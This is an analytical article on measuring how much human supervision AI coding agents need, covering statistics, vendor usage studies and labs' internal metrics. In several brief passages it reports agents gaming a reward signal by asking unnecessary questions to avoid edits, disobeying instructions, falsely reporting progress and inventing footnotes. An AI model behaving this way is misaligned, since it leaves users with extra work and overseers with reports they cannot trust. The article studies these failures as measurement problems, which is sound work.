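Suppose a user counts interventions in each working session, using one model in some sessions and another model in the rest. Let σ be the standard deviation between sessions with the same model, and Δ the true difference between the two models' averages. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the user needs about this many sessions per model:

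n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Sessions vary widely, from a quick fix to a day of debugging, so we assume that σ is 6 interventions.

| True difference per session | Sessions needed per model | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 intervention | 576 | 1,152 |
| 2 interventions | 144 | 288 |
| 4 interventions | 36 | 72 |
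| 6 interventions | 16 | 32 |

Two fewer interventions per session would be a worthwhile improvement, but a user running two sessions a day would need 144 working days to detect it. That is longer than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months apart. With ten sessions per model, about what someone might manage in the first two weeks, the user could reliably detect only a difference of 7.6 or more interventions per session.

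Giving both models the same tasks would reduce the number of sessions needed, because much of the variation comes from the tasks. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' intervention counts on the same task, the number of tasks needed is about 16(1 − ρ)σ²/Δ². With ρ = 0.75 and a difference Δ of two interventions, that is 36 tasks. Each task has to be done twice, so the total is 72 sessions instead of 288.

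These figures assume that sessions are independent. A user learns little more from five sessions on the same bug than from one, so the number of sessions needed could be higher.

### Biases that remain in a large sample

More sessions reduce the effect of chance, but they don't show whether the model caused the difference. If the user became more skilled while switching models, and this alone reduced interventions by two per session, the user would probably detect the reduction with 288 sessions and credit the new model.

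Luu thinks much of the skill in using agents is working around their failures, so this kind of learning could easily matter. Harnesses change as well. Luu once added a line to his agents' instructions telling them to re-read the instructions whenever the harness had condensed the conversation. Agents had been disobeying him a few times a day, but after the change they did so only once every week or two. Later the line no longer seemed necessary. Luu doesn't know whether it had ever worked, whether he had been unlucky before adding it, or whether the AI companies had since built the same reminder into their products.

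Expectations can also bias comparisons when users know which model they have, since people interrupt a model less if they trust it. Max Bittker, who runs a start-up that makes training environments for AI models, told Luu how easy it is to be amazed by a new model and then realise that you were still using the old one. Users' impressions of time saved are also unreliable, because developers have misjudged even whether AI tools made them faster or slower.

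A change in tasks can bias the comparison the other way. People tend to give harder jobs to a model they trust, and harder jobs need more help. If a user intervenes as often as before but on more ambitious projects, the model might be much better.

### Better ways for one person to compare models

In 2024 Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, suggested that people keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can't quite do, and retry them with each new model. Willison quoted the advice on his blog, but by November 2025 models had solved his old tasks one by one, and he admitted that he had fallen behind on his own collection.

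A user's list of tasks that an old model failed can mislead if tasks are added after a single failure. Suppose the old model succeeds half the time on a certain kind of task, and a user has saved 20 of its failures. A new model that is no better will solve about ten of them, which would look like a large improvement. The user can avoid this by running both models several times on each task. The list should also include some tasks that the old model usually passes, because failures alone can't show where the new model is worse.

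It's better for users to compare how much supervision two models need without knowing which is which. A colleague or a script can make two copies of the project, assign a different model to each, and hide the names. Both models should have the same harness and opening instructions, and the user should decide beforehand what counts as an intervention. The order should be random, since the user will know more about the problem the second time. A model's speed or writing style may still reveal which one it is during the session, but a reviewer who sees only the finished code is less likely to guess.

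Mollick has since proposed a more formal version for organisations in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*. He recommends testing models on the organisation's actual work, running each task several times and having experts assess the results. In a small demonstration, he asked several models ten times each to rate a dubious business idea, delivering guacamole by drone, from 1 to 10. Each model's answers were fairly consistent, but the models differed widely. When the spread within each model is that small, even a few runs can separate them. Luu's code-speeding task had the opposite pattern and would need about 19 runs per set-up to separate the best from the worst, by the same formula as before.

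For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), one of its researchers tried to hand three pieces of real work to AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. A task counted as done only if the result was good enough to use. The researcher also forecast when an AI would first complete each task to that standard.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
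|---|---|---:|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | Claude Code made a working site, but many of its predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data supplied by the researcher | Opus 4.5 produced a readable draft with so many small errors that rewriting it seemed easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
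| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The trial doesn't compare an old model with a new one, and one person chose the tasks and judged the results. But anyone can repeat it with their own work when a new model comes out, and the written forecasts make it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

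It also shows that counting interventions can miss an improvement. The article's first draft left out graphs, links and some of the survey questions. The researcher gave Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments in all, and the result was still unusable. If a later model produced a publishable article after the same 40 comments, the count wouldn't change, but the researcher would no longer have to write the article.

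The publishing task took the researcher only about two hours by hand, most of it tedious copying, but it was hard to leave the agent alone with it. Once, the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its invented footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. Nothing was sent, and the researcher was able to step in. This would count as one intervention, although only someone already watching could have made it.

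## Usage records of coding agents

A programmer working alone would need hundreds of sessions to detect a modest fall in interventions. Companies that run coding agents have records of millions of sessions, so chance is much less of a problem for them. But the records show how much supervision users gave, which may differ from how much the model needed, and both the users and their tasks change from month to month.

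### What a product can record

A turn is the agent's work between a human message and the agent's next stop. A product can log how long each turn lasted and how many actions the agent took, such as reading a file or running a command. It can also log whether the user approved the actions one by one, whether the user interrupted, and whether the agent stopped to ask a question. Any of these could be a proxy for how much supervision the agent needs, but all of them can change for other reasons.

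| Record | Change that suggests a lighter burden | Other causes of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Turn length | Longer turns | A slower model, a wait for tests to finish, or a user who has left the room |
| Approvals | Fewer actions approved by hand | The user changed a setting |
| Interruptions | Fewer | The user stopped watching |
| The agent's questions | Fewer | The agent guesses when it should ask |
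| Actions per prompt | More | A roundabout route to the answer, or a more detailed prompt |

These records also leave out most of the reviewing, which people often do in another program, and any errors that turn up weeks later.

### Very long turns

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked per turn in customers' interactive sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed near 45 seconds, and almost every percentile below the 99th was about as steady.

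So the typical turn didn't change. Someone who sends the agent 50 messages a day would have one of these very long turns about every 20 working days. A small group of users can also shift the figure. If enthusiasts account for 2% of all turns, and 5% of their turns last more than 45 minutes, the 99.9th percentile will be at least about 45 minutes regardless of how long other users' turns are. The hour without a serious correction that Alderson described could consist of many short turns, so it might not affect this figure.

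Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the rise in turn length, because it was smooth across model releases. If turn length depended only on the model's abilities, it would jump at each release and stay level in between. The steady rise suggests a cause that changes gradually, such as users' trust, the ambition of their projects, or the product itself.

This is a good argument against an immediate effect of new models, but not against a delayed one. Willison took six weeks to decide that Opus 4.5 was a turning point. If other users also took weeks to learn what a model could do, and some took longer than others, a sudden improvement would show up as a gradual rise in turn length.

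The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, but there is no reason to think the models had got worse. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users changed the mix of sessions. It also suggests that people returning from holiday switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. A better model could also shorten turns by finishing the same job sooner. Turn length is therefore a poor measure of progress unless we also know what the agent was doing.

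Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, separated the longest turns by model in *AI Agent Autonomy* and concluded that Opus 4.7 had increased how long agents could run. But its chart only weakly supports this. The 99.9th-percentile turn length for Opus 4.6 held at around 70 to 100 minutes, while that for Opus 4.7 started lower, spiked above 150 minutes and then settled near 90. By late April 2026 there was no clear difference between the two. The spike could reflect early adopters trying the new model on unusually long jobs.

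Agents also spent some of those minutes idle. In a small sample of very long runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that spent over three hours waiting for automated tests and deployment, and another that only checked something every ten minutes.

The company also reports that 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. It defines supervision as the share of a turn's time that involves a person, and counts anything up to 30% as low. By this definition, long turns would look less supervised even if people spent the same number of minutes on them. Five minutes of attention is 50% of a ten-minute turn but under 6% of a 90-minute one.

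### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Approvals and interruptions would then be two ways of supervising the agent, and a fall in one could mean only that people had switched to the other. This seems plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

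Heavy users may also have behaved differently from the start. Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that often may have been willing to turn off approvals in their first week.

Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for stopping in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

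| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
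| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions supplied context or a correction, and some of that context may have been information the agent could not have known. Even a perfect model would sometimes be interrupted. The interruption rate could also fall without the model making fewer mistakes. For example, if Anthropic made the product fast enough to eliminate the second category of interruptions, the rate for experienced users would drop from 9% to about 7.5% of turns.

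Answering Claude's questions is also part of supervising it. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions may be worthwhile, because answering one usually takes less time than undoing a wrong guess. An agent that never asked would look more autonomous in the records, but its users would have more mistakes to fix.

### Who makes the decisions

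Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the work was finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

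Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average. The average was about 8 when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. So the number of actions per prompt partly measures how much the user chose to delegate.

The number of actions an agent takes per prompt also depends on how well the user knows the subject. The study rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. A typical prompt led to about five actions in a novice's session and about 12 in an expert's. Some of this gap exists because experts do different work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale added 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, the increase is about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

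The remaining 41% is still a large difference between people using the same family of model. But the rating partly depends on the model's performance. One of its three criteria is whether the user tends to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct the user, so a model that made fewer mistakes would give experts fewer chances to show their expertise.

Interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per action fall, if users get more actions from each prompt as they gain experience. Suppose beginners interrupt 5% of turns and get five actions from each prompt, while experienced users interrupt 9% and get 12. The beginners then interrupt once per 100 actions and the experienced users 0.75 times. This is only an illustration, because the two Anthropic studies group people differently, one by number of sessions and the other by expertise.

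The June study also found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. This would fit with newer models leaving fewer bugs, which would give programmers less to supervise. But the share could also have fallen because people started using Claude Code for other things. Writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20% of sessions, and among users outside software, the fastest-growing groups included managers, salespeople and lawyers. The number of bug-fixing sessions may even have risen. If total sessions doubled from 100 to 200, for example, those spent fixing bugs would have increased from 33 to 38.

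Anthropic had a model read each session's transcript and judge whether users had achieved what they set out to do. A stricter measure, verified success, also required hard evidence such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Judged from the transcript, 77% of novices' sessions and about 91% to 92% of the others were at least partly successful. Anthropic suggests that managers may score well on the strict measure partly because they are more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

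The study left out non-interactive runs, which are a substantial share of activity. Leaving them out could become a serious problem for tracking supervision. If people move a job out of interactive sessions once the agent can do it reliably alone, the remaining sessions will contain mostly jobs that still need a person. The interactive records could then show no improvement, even if the models had improved a lot.

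### Sessions that developers publish

Some developers publish their own records, so outside researchers can study them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from public projects whose developers had installed a logging tool called Entire. By September 2026 the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. Entire links each session to the code the developer eventually saved, so the researchers could replay the agent's edits and see which lines the developer kept.

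In the September data, developers kept 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote, up from 44.3% in the first release in April. A change in how people divide the coding with agents can't explain this rise on its own. People kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote virtually all the code and 55.9% when they shared the work, so no mixture of the two would give 44.3%. But the number of repositories had more than tripled since April, and Claude Code's share of the sessions had fallen from 85% to 69%, so different users, projects or agents could account for the rise. The researchers also point out that people may keep more code because they check it less carefully.

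In the dataset's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in about 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, despite several major model releases.

That is evidence against a large fall in supervision during those months, but it is compatible with better models doing more of the work. The share of sessions in which agents wrote virtually all the saved code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%. The pushback rate in a group of prompts about web interfaces was 74%, so a shift towards interface design could also raise the overall rate, even if the models were getting better at it.

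A pushback isn't always the model's fault, because the category includes users who change their minds. Some interruptions also waste very little work. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, users stopped the agent right after it handed over a finished plan, before it had changed any code, although this step made up only 0.1% of all actions.

Baumann and colleagues note two further limits. About 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes Entire. The dataset also leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent wrote, so some of the worst failures are missing.

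*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from the first SWE-chat release and other public logs. The researchers used a model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, then made a second pass to discard poorly supported cases. Human reviewers checked a sample of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them to be genuine.

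The number of episodes per user message fell significantly between February 2025 and April 2026, as it would if agents needed less supervision. But much of the decline could have come from developers switching from code-editor agents to command-line ones. Agents built into code editors had 0.132 episodes per message, compared with 0.051 for those run from the command line, and the command-line sessions came mostly from the later months. The researchers checked the mix of failure types separately for each kind of tool, but they report the overall trend only for both combined. They couldn't compare models because many logs didn't record which model the developer had used.

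The mix of failures also shifted away from faulty code and toward agents disobeying instructions and falsely reporting progress. A false report enters the count only if the developer notices it, so false reports could become more common without the count rising.

These figures depend heavily on definitions. Tang and colleagues cite a pushback rate of 41% of turns from the first SWE-chat release. Their own rate for command-line sessions, most of which came from that release, was about an eighth as high. They grouped messages about one problem into a single episode and kept only well-supported cases, whereas the SWE-chat team classified every message. Either rate could be used to follow a trend, but comparing an early figure from one study with a later figure from the other would be meaningless.

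### When no intervention means no interest

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can take on a reported issue, work on it alone and submit a pull request, which is a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examines 7,581 of these pull requests, made between August and November 2025. The researchers counted an intervention whenever a developer's comment set the agent working again. They found no interventions in 58% of the pull requests and a median of two in the rest.

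The 58% overstates how often Copilot managed alone, because maintainers never merged 38% of those requests. They rejected or abandoned only 22% of the requests in which someone had intervened. One likely reason for the difference is that people don't bother to correct work they have decided not to use.

Developers had added their own changes to 38% of the requests merged without an intervention. That leaves about 1,700 requests, or 22% of the total, that maintainers merged without sending the agent back or adding code themselves. Maintainers may still have spent time reviewing these.

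Sohail and colleagues also read 20 requests closely and found that some developers gave Copilot the same issue several times, getting a new pull request each time. A failed first attempt would then show no interventions, even though the developer had to start again. Measuring the burden properly would require following each issue until it was resolved and adding up the human work across all attempts.

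### How an average can hide an improvement

A composition effect is a change in an average that comes from a change in who uses a tool or what they use it for, not from a change in the model. It can be large enough to make a real improvement look like a decline. Suppose a company has experienced users and beginners, all of whom intervene only when the agent needs help. The company then releases a better model, which attracts many new beginners.

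| Group | Sessions before | Interventions per session | Sessions after | Interventions per session |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced users | 800 | 2.0 | 800 | 1.5 |
| Beginners | 200 | 8.0 | 1,200 | 6.0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3.2 | 2,000 | 4.2 |

Both groups need 25% fewer interventions, yet the average rises by 31%, because beginners now account for 60% of the sessions rather than 20%. The company can correct for this by applying the old proportions to the new figures:

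0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 2.4

The adjusted average falls from 3.2 to 2.4, which is the same 25% improvement that each group saw.

An influx of beginners could instead lower Claude Code's interruption rate, since beginners interrupt less. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and beginners 5%, and the beginners' share of turns rises from 20% to 60%, the overall rate falls by about a fifth, from 8.2% to 6.6%, even though neither the model nor anyone's behaviour has changed.

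Reweighting corrects only for differences that the company has recorded. If experienced users give the better model harder projects, the adjusted average will understate the gain. People also move between groups from one month to the next as beginners gain experience.

### Changing only the model

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. If a product gives each new session one of two models at random, the users and tasks in both groups will be similar on average, even in ways nobody recorded. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports trials of this kind, known as A/B tests, on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The researchers could change the model while keeping the rest of the product the same.

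OpenHands asked users to rate the agent from one to five stars after each piece of work. The trials covered more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. Switching to a stronger model changed satisfaction by 6% to 8%, while changes to the harness, such as a different way of planning, changed it by less than 3%. Benchmark scores were poor predictors of which model users preferred. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven kinds of task.

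Only about 5% of the sessions received a rating. To make use of the others, the researchers trained a program to predict ratings from features such as the user's tone and whether the agent saved its code. They then estimated the average satisfaction with each version of the agent as

average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. Because the program makes predictions for both kinds of session, an error that affects both equally cancels out. This made the confidence intervals about 40% narrower than those of an ordinary A/B test.

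The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions are otherwise alike. Chen and colleagues found that they mostly were, except that users had sent more messages in the rated ones. This matters for tracking supervision because the ratings overrepresent sessions with more back-and-forth. Ratings also measure satisfaction rather than supervision. A user might enjoy working closely with one model and give fewer stars to another that needed less help but wrote dull explanations.

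The same design could measure interventions and human time directly. If the number of interventions per session has a standard deviation of 6, as in the earlier example, a company would need about 57,600 sessions per model to detect a difference of 0.1 interventions per session. Anthropic's June study had nearly seven times that many sessions.

*Real-time RL for Composer* describes an A/B test in which Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, tried new versions of its own model, Composer 1.5, on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small and reported by the vendor, but the test changed only the model.

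Cursor had also trained the model on signals from real use, which makes such measures less trustworthy. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which summarises the company's post, some versions learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. An edit the agent never makes can't annoy the user or disappear from the code later, but the user still has to answer the question.

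## AI laboratories' measures of their own work

An AI company can learn more from its employees' work with agents than from its customers'. For privacy reasons, Anthropic can't inspect customers' sessions by hand, and it can't see what became of their code. It can read its employees' sessions, look at the results and ask the employees about them. Employees are also a more stable group than the users of a fast-growing product. The drawback is that the company both takes the measurements and decides which to publish.

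### Fewer messages, then fewer interventions

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) compares 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Users sent an average of 6.2 messages per session in February and 4.1 in August. If those counts include the opening request, follow-up messages fell from 5.2 to 3.1, a drop of 40%. The longest run of actions that Claude took without human input averaged 9.8 in February and 21.2 in August.

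Easier work doesn't seem to explain the fall in messages. Anthropic estimated the difficulty of each session's task on a scale from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for work that would take an expert weeks or months, and the average rose from 3.2 to 3.8. But the kind of work changed a lot. Building new features went from 14.3% of sessions to 36.9%, and design or planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. An agent building a feature may take more actions per message than one helping to track down a bug, whichever model is running it, and Anthropic doesn't break down the fall in messages by kind of work. Claude Code also came out as a research preview in February 2025, so some of the change probably came from improvements to a new product and from staff learning to use it.

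Anthropic also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude. Some spent more time on a type of task with Claude than without it, because they had to clean up its code or work out what the code did, and a count of messages doesn't include that time.

A later series includes the month when Alderson noticed the change in his own work. Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions in employees' Claude Code sessions fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3, between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the success rate on the hardest of four classes of task doubled. If people had just stopped paying attention, interventions would also have fallen, but more of the work should have failed. The two results together are therefore better evidence that the model needed less supervision than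 either is alone.

The intervention count appears to cover sessions of every difficulty, while the success rate covers only the hardest, so the figures don't show that hard tasks needed fewer interventions. With only two dates, we can't tell whether interventions fell mostly before or after the release of Opus 4.5 in late November. The average also depends on how engineers divide their work into sessions. An engineer who intervenes six times in one long session averages 6, while a colleague who does the same work but starts a new session halfway through averages 3.

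We also can't join the two series into one. For August 2025, the earlier series has 4.1 user messages per session and the later one has 5.4 interventions. Since a session can't contain more corrections than messages, the later count probably includes other acts, such as interrupting or refusing an action, or comes from a different sample of sessions.

### Success without correction

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the share of employees' sessions in which Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction. It divides the tasks into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. On open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the share rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

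In one example Anthropic gives, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says the work would normally have taken two to three days.

The gain looks even larger when measured in corrections per session. If corrections come at random, and every session that missed the standard needed at least one, the average number per session is −ln(s), where s is the share of sessions with none. This average falls from 1.35 to 0.27, a factor of about five. Alderson guessed the same factor for Opus 4.5, but the match is a coincidence, because Anthropic's six-month period begins at about the time he was writing.

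A Claude model judges which sessions succeeded. A model judge of this kind receives the session record and the criteria for success, and returns a verdict. If an engineer tells the agent to undo a change and use an existing function instead, the judge should mark a correction. But it can't count fixes made in another program or errors found later, which don't appear in session records.

Model judges make mistakes even about what is in the record. Anthropic used Claude as a related classifier to detect human involvement in customers' agent actions, and checked its results by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none.

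Mistakes matter less for a trend if they stay constant. Let s be the true share of successful sessions, a the chance that the judge passes a real success, and b the chance that it passes a failure. Then

measured share = a × s + b × (1 − s)

If the judge passes 90% of successes (a = 0.9) and 20% of failures (b = 0.2), a measured rise from 26% to 76% would mean a true rise from about 9% to 80%, so the judge's mistakes would have hidden part of the gain. It is a bigger problem if the judge becomes more lenient, or if agents get better at making failures look like successes. If the true share had stayed at 26% while the judge went from passing no failures to passing one in five, the measured share would have risen by 15 points. This worry is realistic, because Tang and colleagues found that false reports of progress make up a growing share of agents' failures. But to produce the whole 50-point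 rise, the judge would have to pass about two thirds of all failures. Anthropic could check by having engineers grade a random sample of sessions from each month without seeing the judge's verdicts.

Changes in the work staff give Claude are harder to rule out. Anthropic warns that they can cause short-term fluctuations, but they could also cause a lasting trend. Staff learn what Claude is good at, and they give it jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In the 2025 survey, they estimated that such jobs made up 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Suppose Claude succeeds in 26 of 100 open-ended sessions, and staff then add 100 sessions on a type of problem it solves 90% of the time. The success rate rises to 58% with no change in the model. Harder problems within the same class would bias the rate downward.

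In one test, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to do the same task, which is to make code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedups depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, but a change in workload can't explain the rise. Like most public benchmarks, though, the test doesn't involve a supervisor.

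### Choosing the next step

Much of supervising an agent is pointing it in a better direction. To see whether models could do some of this themselves, Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had pursued a direction that led the session off course before it recovered.

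Each model received the record up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the rest of the session went, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had left room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

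The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time on a second set of 127 moments, where the researchers' next move had already been strong. Assuming that every decision is one of these two kinds and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, the model would do better than the researchers overall only if detours made up more than two thirds of decisions.

The judge also had evidence that the researcher's step had led the session astray, but no such evidence about the model's step, because nobody had tried it. The model's step could therefore win by sounding sensible, even if it would also have failed.

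Comparing two models with each other is fairer, because both were tested on the same moments. Mythos Preview won about 17 more of the 129 than Opus 4.5 did. If the two results came from independent samples of that size, equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 3.5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The test doesn't measure how many corrections it would save in practice, because each model chose only one step and didn't have to continue the work from there.

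### How much of the work Claude leads

Counts from coding sessions leave out the parts of a researcher's job done elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking the whole job. The title refers to O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, from deciding what to work on to reporting the results, and rated how far current AI automates each one.

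| Level | Role of AI in the task |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | Assists, while a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
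| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

The scale's upper levels differ mainly in how much direction the AI needs, so it partly measures supervision. But it doesn't measure how many minutes of a person's time each level takes, and Epoch AI describes its own ratings as "quite subjective".

Anthropic adopted these levels for its R&D Automation Index, one of the measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By then, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

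According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude then assigned the levels.

This method avoids one problem with session records, because a task stays on the list whether people or agents do it. However, a work record may show that Claude wrote an analysis without showing that somebody spent an afternoon checking it. The list also comes from July, so it may fit the work done in August better than the work done in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated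 work.

The underlying change may also have been smaller than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests. Suppose that the degree of automation varies across tasks along a bell curve, and that each task's level is its degree of automation rounded to the nearest whole number. In August, 26% of the work was above the cut-off for level 4 and about 90% was above the cut-off for level 3, which fixes both the average and the spread. If the spread was the same in February, when 1% was at level 4, the average rose by about 0.9 of a level in six months. That is still fast, but many tasks could have moved from "collaborates" to "leads" at around the same time after a fairly modest reduction in the direction each needed.

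### Interventions in OpenAI's research

OpenAI published a comparable account of its own research in September 2026. The company used an agentic classifier, a model that can investigate a session before labelling it, to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

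Agents therefore completed fewer than half of these tasks without help, whatever their overall success rate. If they succeeded on 70%, for example, they completed fewer than 35% alone. This figure is among the more credible in either company's account because it is unflattering to the company that published it.

The share of successful tasks that needed help would be a poor measure of progress, though, because it leaves out failures. Suppose agents complete 30 of 100 tasks alone and 20 with help, and a better model raises those numbers to 40 and 45. The share of successes that needed help rises from 40% to 53%, even though the better model completes more tasks. The share of all tasks that agents complete without help would be more informative.

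Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that capability charts exaggerate real progress. He focuses on work that models do without help, and by his reading the 80% horizon for that work has been flat.

Success rates on longer tasks can rise while the 80% horizon stays flat. In METR's curve, suppose that the 50% horizon doubles from two hours to four while β falls from 1 to 2/3. The 80% horizon stays at 30 minutes, but success on three-hour tasks rises from 40% to 55%. A researcher who works alongside the agent on long tasks would notice the improvement, but one who wants to know which tasks to leave unwatched would not. For the second researcher, the 80% horizon, which Naam chose, is the better measure.

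But his reading has the same weakness as Anthropic's success rates, though the bias may run in the opposite direction. OpenAI says researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks in each length group also became harder for agents, the horizon could stay flat even as the model improved. Only rerunning a fixed set of tasks with each new model would separate changes in the model from changes in the tasks.

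OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A workday here is eight hours, so one agent per person running around the clock would account for nearly all of this. The ratio does not necessarily mean that each person keeps three agents busy at once.

Some of the help researchers need now comes from agents instead of colleagues. OpenAI found that posts to one of its main technical support channels had declined, and that fewer people came to the office hours where several teams help with experiments. These counts have the advantage of not requiring a model as a judge. However, they measure how much help people need from one another, and a researcher who asks an agent instead may still have to check its answer.

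### More output to review

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much output with the model as without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and developers have overestimated such gains before. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show how much supervision the model needed, because output can also grow when an agent works faster or when one person runs several agents.

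Some of the supervision may have moved to code review. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts lines regardless of their quality. But somebody still has to review those lines, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

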